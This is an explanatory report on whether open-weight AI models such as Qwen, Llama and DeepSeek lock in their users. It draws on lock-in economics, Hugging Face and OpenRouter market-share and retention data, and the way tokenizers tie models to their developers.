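# Do freely modifiable AI models still create lasting dependence?

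## What open weights are and what counts as lasting dependence

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, so that anyone with suitable computers can download it, run it and change it. Well-known examples are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Meta's Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Publishing a model's parameters may not end users' dependence on its developer. Nobody can take back a file that users already hold, but they also need software and chips to run the model, they build things on top of it, and sooner or later they want a better one.

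### Weights, training and derivatives

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Developers set the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast and varied collection of text, images or audio over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding desired outputs and penalising others.

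Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a narrower set of examples, is the part that outsiders can most easily do themselves. A hospital could train a finished general model a little more on radiological images. The experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and many organisations that could never pay that much can afford to fine-tune.

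The same experts use "base model" for the product of pre-training alone. People who modify models also use it for any released model they start from, which is the more useful meaning for a question about dependence. A model made by changing a base model is a derivative. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its DigiChina Project, describes how DeepSeek took smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families and trained them to imitate the reasoning of its own R1. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation. The resulting models are cheaper to run than R1, but they are still Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek is the original developer of R1, but for these smaller models it is an adapter developer, someone who changes a released model and ships or uses the result. Singapore's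 national AI programme is also an adapter developer, because it decided to build its flagship language model on Qwen3.

"Open weights" is a narrower promise than "open source". A programmer can read open-source code and see why the program does what it does. Weights are only numbers, and the data and code that produced them usually stay with the developer. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), in their *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, proposed four labels to keep the differences clear:

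- Open Source AI with Open Data comes with the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the full training data.
- Open Source AI may leave out data that the developer cannot legally or technically share, provided the developer describes it.
- Open Weights AI comes with the weights and the code for running them, under a licence that allows any use.
- Weights Available AI comes with the same files, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country or commercial purpose.

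Developers seldom publish their training data and training code, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Most users of open models can therefore modify a model but cannot reproduce its training. They must wait for someone with the data, code and money to train the next full generation.

### What exactly a user depends on

Meinhardt and colleagues warn that open models do not necessarily free users from dependence on the maker. They point to Huawei, which has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. They say the customer's degree of dependence varies with how much of the technology, from hardware to training data, the seller bundles together. Ben Werdmuller, in the blog post *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, argues that models are easy to swap. An engineer who uses a model through a programming interface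 can switch the software to another model and keep the same prompt. In Werdmuller's view, the contracts and business services around the model are what lock customers in.

Both positions attribute most of the dependence to something other than the weights, so they are closer than they look. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between several things a user might depend on.

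One is a frozen copy, a downloaded version that its developer can neither change nor withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the fact that open weights cannot be recalled among their dangers, but it also gives the user a form of security. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that local hosting guarantees access to the same version with no outside dependency. It estimates that, at early-2025 prices, the chips alone would cost $200,000 or more for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $256,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

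Many users instead rent access to a model and hold no copy of it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service*, studied the Chinese marketplace AI Ping in late 2025 and found that models with the same name differed between hosts in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. A renter depends on the host for all three. But 23 of the marketplace's 29 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, so its users could switch hosts and keep using the same model.

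A user can also depend on a model family, the line of related versions from one developer. Users build up prompts, tests and fine-tunes for a family, and some of these will not work with another. Li and colleagues found that older versions stayed in use after newer ones came out. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still drew visible traffic despite later Qwen releases. They suggest that a version becomes a safe baseline once it has passed a firm's own checks and prompt tuning, but note that a snapshot of traffic cannot prove this.

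Users may also depend on developers for new versions. A downloaded copy works as well as it ever did, but rival models improve, so a user who wants to keep up needs someone to keep releasing new versions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to close their models, and that open releases have continued anyway. If those releases stopped, downloaded copies would still run, but their users would get no newer versions from those developers.

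The last item is the shared stack, which consists of the chips, file formats and tools that many model families use and no single model developer owns. It includes inference engines such as vLLM, which run trained models efficiently. A firm may be able to change models whenever it likes but still find it very hard to leave one maker's chips.

### The economics of lock-in

Economists studied this kind of dependence for decades before language models were sold. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments that are specific to one seller and that a buyer would have to repeat with another, such as learning a software package. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep users with a product they would otherwise leave. Sellers know that lock-in will give them power over customers later, so they compete for customers early. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell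 and Klemperer, 2007) lists penetration pricing, introductory offers and price wars as forms of this competition.

A free download resembles a low introductory price. Meinhardt and colleagues report that open-weight developers, both Chinese and Western, hope to attract many users and direct them to paid products. But making money later is harder than usual. A company that sells printers below cost can charge a great deal for the ink. A developer cannot start charging for a copy it has already given away under a permissive licence, so it has to sell something else, perhaps cloud services or a better version that it keeps closed.

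Network effects can also keep people using a product. They arise when each user benefits from the presence of others, either directly, as with telephones, or indirectly, as with computers, where more owners bring more software. Open models have mostly the indirect kind. A popular model family attracts more guides, more fine-tunes and better-tested code. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, whose work Klemperer summarises, found that expectations matter a great deal. If everyone believes that one firm could always win the market back, they may keep choosing it even when it offers nothing special. Katz and Shapiro also found that a technology with an owner has an advantage over one without, because the owner has a reason to market it strategically.

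Path dependence is the idea that early events, even accidental ones, can determine a much later outcome. The classic example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when its inventor was rearranging the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s engineers had other ways to prevent jams, and some machines had a more sensible layout. But touch typing had developed on QWERTY machines, and David gives three reasons why the standard then became fixed. First, typists' training had to match the keyboard. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each additional machine made QWERTY more worth learning. Third, retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

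Brian Arthur gave a numerical example of a similar idea. In it, the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets 4. Both payoffs rise with the number of adopters, but B's rises faster, and beyond thirty adopters B is the better technology. Newcomers who consider only their immediate payoff all choose A, so B never reaches thirty adopters.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, dispute the conclusions people draw from Arthur's example. A choice can have lasting effects and still have been the best available, or it can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They argue that neither shows a market has failed. In their view, a market fails only when somebody could have seen the mistake and corrected it for less than it was costing. They think this is rare, because whoever sees such a mistake can usually make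 money by correcting it. To illustrate, they recast A and B as rival cities that expect 100 firms to settle. A landowner in A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early arrivals, but a landowner in B could spend up to 2,090 and so would win. They also retell VHS's victory over Betamax, often told as a case of the worse product winning, as a sensible choice by buyers who wanted longer recordings.

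Economists have not settled the argument. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, sides with the critics on the keyboard and finds it an efficient answer to the needs of its time. Klemperer calls the critics' wider doubt about the importance of network effects "probably a minority" view. Their objection is useful when considering open models, because users who stay with a model family may be right to stay. It does not settle the question of power, though, because a firm with excellent reasons for keeping its supplier can still be badly placed when the supplier changes the terms.

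### When a user moves

The decision itself comes down to a simple comparison. Say a rival model is worth *g* more to the user in each period, the user expects to keep it for *n* periods before changing again, and moving costs *S*. The user moves when

*n* × *g* > *S*.

Strictly, later gains should count for a little less than earlier ones, and the online notebook entry *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the rule with that discount. Over a few months, the discount makes little difference.

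Suppose a rival model would be worth $40,000 more per quarter to a firm than its current model, and switching costs $100,000 (these figures are invented). If the firm expects to reconsider its choice after two quarters, the $80,000 gain wouldn't cover the cost of switching, so it stays even though it knows the rival is better. Over three quarters, the gain would be $120,000 and the firm would switch.

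Now suppose that the firm must upgrade anyway, and that moving to the next version within its present family would cost $70,000 in testing and rewritten prompts. The firm will spend at least that much either way, so switching to the rival would cost only $30,000 more, and the firm switches. This assumes that the $40,000 is the rival's advantage over the upgraded model. If the upgrade left the rival less than $15,000 a quarter ahead, the firm would stay.

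Frequent releases therefore can both discourage and encourage switching. They leave less time for the benefits of a switch to outweigh the effort, which favours staying. But they also force users who want to keep up to redo much of their work regularly, and leaving takes less extra effort at those times.

How readily users switch models varies with how much they have built around one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chat assistants, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more, and took this as a sign of low switching costs. That is a reasonable inference for people who use assistants in a browser, but it is little evidence about a company that has spent a year tuning prompts. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on the marketplace OpenRouter, reports that when a model is the first to fit a valuable job,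 its users build workflows around it and stay.

Prices on the same marketplace suggest that people will pay much more to avoid switching models, or at least to use something other than the cheapest adequate one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures from mid-2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models with about 90% of the performance. The paper attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the avoidance of migration costs. Some of it may equally be due to the closed models' better performance, which can decide whether a hard task succeeds, and average prices can't show how much of the premium comes from each. The paper also predicts that switching costs will no longer keep users from changing models once the difference in price and performance is large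 enough.

### Testing each mechanism

Tokenizers, fine-tunes, chips, benchmarks, built-in values and licences could each make a user dependent. For each, it helps to ask how much money or work leaving would take, whether that burden recurs, and who gains leverage from it.

The relevant cost includes staff time and lost quality as well as money, but excludes what the user would have spent on an upgrade anyway.

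Work creates lasting dependence when users must repeat it every time they change model families but can avoid it by staying with one. If every new model requires the work, no matter who made the model, it is a burden but gives users no reason to stay. If users can do the work once, for example by moving their data into a format that every family accepts, it no longer ties them to a family after the first move.

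Leverage is the power to raise a price, tighten terms or decide what users get next. Users can be strongly locked in without anyone having that power over them. Typists were locked in to the QWERTY layout, but no single manufacturer controlled it, because rival typewriter makers could fit it cheaply and, by David's account, did. By contrast, Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit.

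Leverage also does not depend on how many customers actually leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese model services since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. The credible possibility of leaving was enough to affect prices. The paper also predicts that as token prices fall, profits will move towards interfaces and stored data, such as hosted memory services whose contents are costly to export.

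## How concentrated open-weight use is and how fast leaders change

The leading developer of open models has changed twice since late 2023, whereas a leader ought to be hard to displace if open models locked in their users. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models there, including the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They counted downloads and new derivatives, using a tag with which uploaders name the base model, and excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Because download counts don't measure how much a model is run, they added figures from the marketplace OpenRouter on the ten open models that processed the most tokens each month.

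### Three leaders in just over two years

In December 2023, models from the French company Mistral AI were the base for 57% of new derivatives. Meta's Llama then took the lead and peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Llama had fallen to 11% and all European developers together had 4%. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Mistral lost its lead even though it kept releasing models throughout this period.

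The ranking by total downloads changed more slowly, because a running total never shrinks. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

Shares changed fastest on OpenRouter. Llama models processed 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6% in June 2025, then fell to 31.1% by January 2026. By then, MiMo-V2-Flash, which the phone maker Xiaomi had released in December, had 27.2%.

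Llama's share may have shown as zero while people were still using it, because OpenRouter supplied only the top ten models for each month. Growth in the marketplace could also have reduced Llama's share. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reports that OpenRouter's daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. If traffic to open models grew at the same rate and Llama's own traffic stayed constant, its share would have fallen from 37.4% to about 7.5% by April.

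Derivative shares have a similar limitation. They record which models people choose for new projects, when they have the least to lose by trying another family. A company may still be running a model it fine-tuned from Mistral 7B in 2023, but that use would not appear in the 2026 figures. The turnover is therefore good evidence that new projects can choose freely, but much weaker evidence that established users can switch easily.

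### Why the counts disagree

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the same website and found a far less lopsided market. It used Hugging Face's internal logs to analyse 851,000 models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models.

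The difference exists partly because Qwen grew a great deal between August 2025 and February 2026, and partly because the two teams counted different things.

Lambert and Brand tracked only models that produce text. Longpre and colleagues also included image generators, speech models and embedding models, which turn text or pictures into lists of numbers that software can search and compare. In their hand-labelled sample of the most popular models, text generators received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. A developer with half of all text-generator downloads would therefore have about 10% of total downloads.

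Automated downloads also inflate the counts. Hugging Face counts almost any request for a model's files as a download, as Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* explains, so a testing program that fetches a model every hour looks like many users. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, whose developers' automated tests repeatedly fetch OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only one download per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models at least a year old, because automated traffic tends to dominate the figures for older models.

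Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025 but used unfiltered counts from August onwards. Qwen passed Llama in downloads almost immediately after that change. Since the margin was under 2 million downloads, the exact date deserves little weight, and some of Qwen's later acceleration could be traffic that the earlier filter would have removed. Download counts can also understate use, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

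The last difference is in who gets credit for a download. Many people who run models on their own computers download a copy that someone other than the developer has compressed or converted. In their ranking, Longpre and colleagues credit those downloads to whoever uploaded the copy. Three groups that specialise in this work, including lmstudio-community, together had more than 22% of recent downloads. Some of the models they distribute are Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the 4.6% and 9.6% understate how many people were using those developers' models. For their charts of market share over time, Longpre and colleagues instead credit the developer of the base model. They consider both methods valid.

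The answer to "who leads?" therefore depends on the question:

| What the figure measures | Source | Period | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of text models | Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% |
| Downloads of text models with 250 billion or more parameters | Lambert and Brand | To early 2026 | DeepSeek 47% |
| Tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten busiest open models | Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% |
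| Downloads of new models of every kind, credited to the uploader | Longpre and colleagues | Year to August 2025 | lmstudio-community 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6%, Comfy 5.4%, Qwen 4.6% |

The derivative shares are probably the most useful figures for judging dependence, because someone who fine-tunes a model has invested in it. But they leave out everyone who has built prompts and software around an unmodified model. OpenRouter's figures include those people, but Longpre and colleagues decided against using them because they considered OpenRouter's user base too narrow and its figures skewed towards models that are not available through other services.

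### The second half of 2026

Qwen was still well ahead in August 2026, though the size of its lead depended on the source. Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report published a day earlier counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, which may explain some of the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that, by Hugging Face's count, Google had 418 million downloads for the year and Meta had 227 million.

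The same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 4.7 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of Llama. People added 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year. This steady pace suggests that Qwen has become a routine choice, since launches alone would have produced bursts. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), published in October by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, put Qwen's share of language-model downloads at half and Meta's at 5%, down from 30%.

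Qwen remained the main base for derivatives throughout this period. It has now led for longer than Mistral or Llama did, so the earlier turnover is not a reliable guide to what happens next. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that concentration had fallen steeply up to early 2024 and then begun to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. They suggest that the market may go through cycles, in which a new technology spreads users among many developers before use concentrates again around a few leaders.

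### Putting a number on concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

When shares are in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

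For new derivatives in February 2026, Qwen's 69% share adds 69² = 4,761 to the index, and Llama's 11% adds 11² = 121. Lambert and Brand put the share of Google's Gemma models at about 10%, which adds another 100. The remaining 10% or so is divided among smaller developers and can add at most about 100 more. The index is therefore roughly 5,000, as it would be in a market with two equal firms.

The download shares from Longpre and colleagues indicate much lower concentration. Their ten largest uploaders contribute about 460 points to the concentration index, and everyone else can add at most about 100. The total is roughly 500, equivalent to twenty firms with equal shares. The same website therefore looks highly concentrated when measured by the base models of new text derivatives, but fairly open when measured by the uploaders of every kind of recent model.

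Downloads are also spread very unevenly across individual files. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that, among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten had 24.8% of the downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. But the leader, with 9.1%, was a small embedding model, so these figures are weak evidence of which company's language models people rely on.

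A more basic limitation of the HHI is that it doesn't show which model family holds each share. Mistral's 57% alone put the index for new derivatives above 3,200 in December 2023, and Llama's 44% alone put it above 1,900 in August 2024. The index shows a concentrated market on all three dates, but not that the leader was different each time.

High concentration can arise without any lock-in. Suppose every user compares all the models at the start of each project and picks the best. If one model is slightly better for most purposes, nearly everyone will choose it, then choose another once a better one appears. Lambert and Brand make a similar point about Chinese and American models, where a small lead in performance went with a large lead in adoption. In such a market, the leader can lose its position within months and has little power to raise prices or tighten terms. Under lock-in, the leader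 would keep its share even after its models had fallen behind.

The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 comes close to a test of this. Meta already had a large base of users, and many should have moved to the new version if they were tied to Llama. But Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share on OpenRouter collapsed after the release and that its downloads levelled off.

DeepSeek's large following did not guarantee a quick start for its next model either. Lambert and Brand compared new models with others of similar size at the same number of days after release, using the tenth most-downloaded model as the benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 was below the benchmark at every checkpoint, even though DeepSeek led its size class, and only later climbed to fourth place in total downloads. OpenAI had no recent open releases to build on, but the larger of its gpt-oss models had about 20 times as many downloads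 as its benchmark after 180 days.

### Whether the same users stay

Market shares can't settle whether users depend on an open model, because they mix newcomers with existing users. Strong evidence would come from tracking firms that run the same open model for similar work and seeing which ones switch when a rival becomes better or cheaper at that work. If firms with many fine-tunes and carefully adjusted prompts stayed much more often than firms with few, switching costs would be the likely reason. It would also help to see how users responded when a developer raised the price of its hosted service or tightened its licence.

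*State of AI*, the OpenRouter study, comes closest to tracking individual users. OpenRouter staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote it, and both companies have a commercial interest in the market. It grouped users by the month they first used a model and recorded how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. For two closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the groups that kept the most users still had about 40% of them after five months.

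Open models did worse. All groups of Llama 4 Maverick users had similarly poor retention. DeepSeek had heavy traffic but no stable core of early users either. Some of those who left DeepSeek came back, though. Activity among people who started using R1 in April 2025 rose again around the third month, and activity in the July 2025 group for a version of V3 rose similarly around the second. The study attributes this to users trying the alternatives and finding DeepSeek better for their work. If so, they were able to leave and chose to return.

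Retention is especially hard to measure for open models because someone who stops using DeepSeek on OpenRouter may have moved to another host or started running the model on their own machines. The study would count that person as lost even though they still depend on the same model, so the low retention figures probably overstate how many users abandoned open models. The figures also can't show whether the users who stayed had a better option.

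Fradkin examined where a new model's users come from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 70B showed no obvious change. Llama's traffic also did not fall when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model that might have drawn users away. Llama users may have been stuck, but it is equally possible that they were doing different work or that most of Gemini's users were new to the marketplace.

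A later, larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. The study found that a leading model usually kept its position for only a few months. The ten most-used models in late 2025 had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

The Azure records, which cover individual firms, show much less movement from day to day. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, in which a firm tries other models on a small scale while keeping its main one. This pattern is consistent with lock-in, but also with firms having compared the alternatives and being satisfied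 with their current model.

Switching on OpenRouter takes little technical effort, so the economists who discussed this research at an MIT workshop were surprised that older models often kept their users. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* offers three explanations. Testing a new model may be expensive, users may have built their applications around the old one, or the models may be good at different things. Only the first two are switching costs. None of these studies can distinguish among the three explanations, because none measures how well each model performs on a particular user's work.

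### Old models that people keep downloading

In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B still had the most downloads of any text model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand counted 152.4 million, against 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B and 63 million for the newer Qwen3-8B. These are totals since release, which favour older models. Llama 3.1 8B had been available for about 22 months, Qwen2.5-7B for 20 and Qwen3-8B for 13. Llama still leads narrowly in average monthly downloads, with about 6.9 million against 6.7 million for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.8 million for Qwen3-8B.

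Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models more than 500 million times in 2025 alone. That is higher than Lambert and Brand's total for all Llama models since late 2023, so the two totals were clearly counted differently, and both are best treated as rough estimates.

Automated traffic explains some of this persistence. Hugging Face's August 2026 report found no model from 2026 among the 25 most-downloaded, while 13 of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, about three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Much of that model's traffic is probably software fetching the same file repeatedly.

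Some of this use may reflect real dependence. A company that uses an embedding model to search its documents stores a list of numbers for each document. Numbers from one model can't be used with another, so the company must process every document again if it changes models. This makes switching harder, but it gives the model's developer hardly any leverage because the company can keep using its free copy indefinitely.

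The derivative figures are harder to dismiss as automated traffic. Meta and Google released few open models in the year to early 2026, yet Llama and Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives. People kept building on these models even though newer and often stronger ones were available. Familiar tools, working code or a good fit with the task could all explain that choice.

Meta gained little from the continued use of its older models. Llama 4 failed to attract a similar following, which suggests that many users were attached to a particular model they already knew how to use rather than to its developer.

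## Tokenizers and prompt formats

Outsiders find it hard to replace a model's tokenizer, the fixed component that splits text into the numbered pieces, or tokens, that the model reads and writes. People who only chat with a model can ignore the tokenizer, because every model comes with its own. It matters more to developers who want to combine two models, train one on another, or improve a model in a language that its original developer neglected.

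### How the tokenizer becomes part of the model

Most current models use byte-pair encoding. The developer takes a large sample of text and treats each byte, the unit in which computers store characters, as a separate token. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

Suppose the sample contains "the" three times, "then" twice and "hen" once. The letters h and e appear together six times, more than any other pair, so "he" becomes a token. Next, t comes before "he" five times, so "the" becomes a token. The most common pair is now "the" and n, which gives "then". The result, as Liquid AI's *Tokenizer Expansion* explains, is an ordered list of merge rules that the tokenizer applies to new text. With these three rules, "then" is one token, but "hen" is two, "he" and n.

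Each token's number points to a row in a large table called the embedding table. The row is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and these numbers are set during training along with all the other weights. To write text, the model produces a list of the same length and compares it with a row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a probability of coming next. Some models use the same table for input and output, while others use two.

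According to its configuration file, Llama 3.2 3B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and rows of 3,072 numbers. It uses a single table, whose size is

128,256 × 3,072 = 394,002,432.

That is about 12% of the model's 3.2 billion parameters. The rest of the model has learned to work with these particular rows. Row 5,000 stands for different pieces of text in Llama and Qwen, so Llama would misinterpret token numbers from Qwen's tokenizer. For this reason, *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024) describes a trained model as "bound" to its tokenizer.

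Someone who changes a model's tokenizer can still keep much of the embedding table. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *CSD*, counted 108,581 tokens that Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 share, or 72% of Qwen3's vocabulary. Someone moving Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3's tokenizer could copy the rows for those tokens and would need new rows, totaling about 132 million numbers, for the other 43,088. Even the copied rows may not fit perfectly, since GPT-2 predicted text less well when Minixhofer and colleagues kept its vocabulary but changed the rule for dividing text into tokens.

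### What a shared tokenizer makes easy

Two models with the same tokenizer can work together in ways that others can't. The most important is token-level distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position in the text, training reduces the quantity

Σ *p*(*t*) × log[*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)],

where *p*(*t*) is the teacher's probability for token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree. The sum only makes sense if *t* is the same piece of text for both. A teacher that produces 50,000 probabilities has no direct match in a student that produces 32,000, as Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, point out.

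*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) calls the consequence "teacher-tokenizer lock-in". Someone committed to Llama 3.2 1B could distil a larger Llama into it, but not a stronger Qwen3 or Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Training the student on text the teacher generates avoids the problem, and DeepSeek did this when it trained Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. But the text contains only the tokens the teacher generated, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

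Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, name two more uses that normally need matching tokenizers. In model merging, an adapter developer combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, so each row of the embedding matrix must stand for the same token in both. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one.

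All three uses favour a model family with many sizes. A firm that runs a large Qwen model can use a small Qwen as its draft model, whereas a small Llama would need extra work. A developer that publishes a full range of sizes therefore gives its users a reason to stay, even if it charges them nothing.

### Languages with too few tokens

A tokenizer also determines how efficiently a model handles each language. Byte-pair encoding gives most of the vocabulary to strings that were common in the sample, so words in less common languages break into many small pieces. Researchers measure this as fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

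Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, built its LFM2 tokenizer for English, computer code and seven other languages. It later expanded the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on the same texts, so the ratios in the table apply to tokens per word as well as to total length.

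| Language | Tokens under the old tokenizer, relative to the new one |
|---|---|
| Thai | 4.0 times as many |
| Bengali | 3.35 times |
| Vietnamese | 2.6 times |
| Hindi | 2.4 times |
| Arabic | 1.4 times |
| English | 1.01 times |

Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. When Minixhofer and colleagues gave it tokenizers made for a single language, texts took 30% fewer tokens in French, 47% fewer in Russian and 83% fewer in Tamil. The original tokenizer therefore used almost six times as many tokens for Tamil as its replacement. This is a demanding comparison, since each replacement could devote a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to one language, but it still shows how unevenly the original tokenizer handled different languages.

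A model runs once for every token it writes, so a Hindi speaker using the old LFM2 tokenizer waited through 2.4 times as many steps for the same answer. Hosted services usually charge by the token, so these users also pay more, and their documents reach the model's maximum text length sooner. Price lists are therefore misleading, because a model that costs 20% less per token than its rival costs more overall for a user whose language needs twice as many tokens with that model's tokenizer.

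Adding tokens for every language would slow the model down for people whose language gains little from them. A phone must read the whole output table each time it produces a token. Smith and colleagues found that doubling the vocabulary slowed each token by 7–10%, depending on the device. They estimated the overall change in writing speed by multiplying the factor by which the token count fell by the relative speed per token. For Hindi on a phone, that gives 2.38 × 0.91, or about 2.2 times the old speed. For English it gives 1.01 × 0.91, a loss of roughly 8–9%. A vocabulary of 256,000 would have cut the phone's speed per token by 37%, so Liquid AI stopped at 128,000. The slowdown is smaller for large models in data centres, where the table is a much smaller share of the weights.

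The original developer decides how much of the tokenizer's vocabulary each language gets, usually before outsiders have seen the model. Vietnamese and Thai are among the worst served, which is a practical concern for builders of Southeast Asian national models. They can accept the tokenizer, choose a model family with a better one, or change it themselves.

### Ways to change a tokenizer

When a model's tokenizer changes, each new token needs an embedding row that works with the rest of the model. Minixhofer and colleagues trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to predict these rows for any tokenizer. When they moved Mistral 7B to GPT-2's tokenizer, its average score on five English tests fell from 76.9 to 73.0. Further training on 800 million tokens raised it to 74.9. They also tested single-language tokenizers for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian without further training,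 and scores on a general knowledge test in those languages fell by 8 to 15 points.

The hypernetwork also worked on a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B it had not been trained for, so one hypernetwork can serve a whole group of derivatives. Training one takes considerable computing power, however. Goddard and Neto needed 39 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train one for a Llama model with a billion parameters.

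Their own method involves no training and took about a minute on one H100. It uses a donor model that already has the new tokenizer. Suppose the donor has a token for "experts" and the model being changed does not. The method approximates the donor's row for "experts" with a weighted sum of its rows for a small set of tokens that both models have, perhaps 64. It then applies the same weights to the other model's rows for those tokens. This works because the tables of separately trained models tend to have a similar geometry.

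*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese model family, describes replacing the 151,000-token tokenizer of three small Qwen3 models with a Portuguese one of 49,000 tokens. This removed about 68% of the parameters in the embedding tables. The models kept much of their performance on the harder tests but lost some on easier ones that depend more directly on predicting text.

Other methods use the original model to train the altered one. In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) gave both models the same text and trained the new rows until the two models passed similar information from word to word. They added more than 80,000 tokens to Gemma 3 12B to improve its Ukrainian. After seven hours of training, the model was almost 50% faster in that language.

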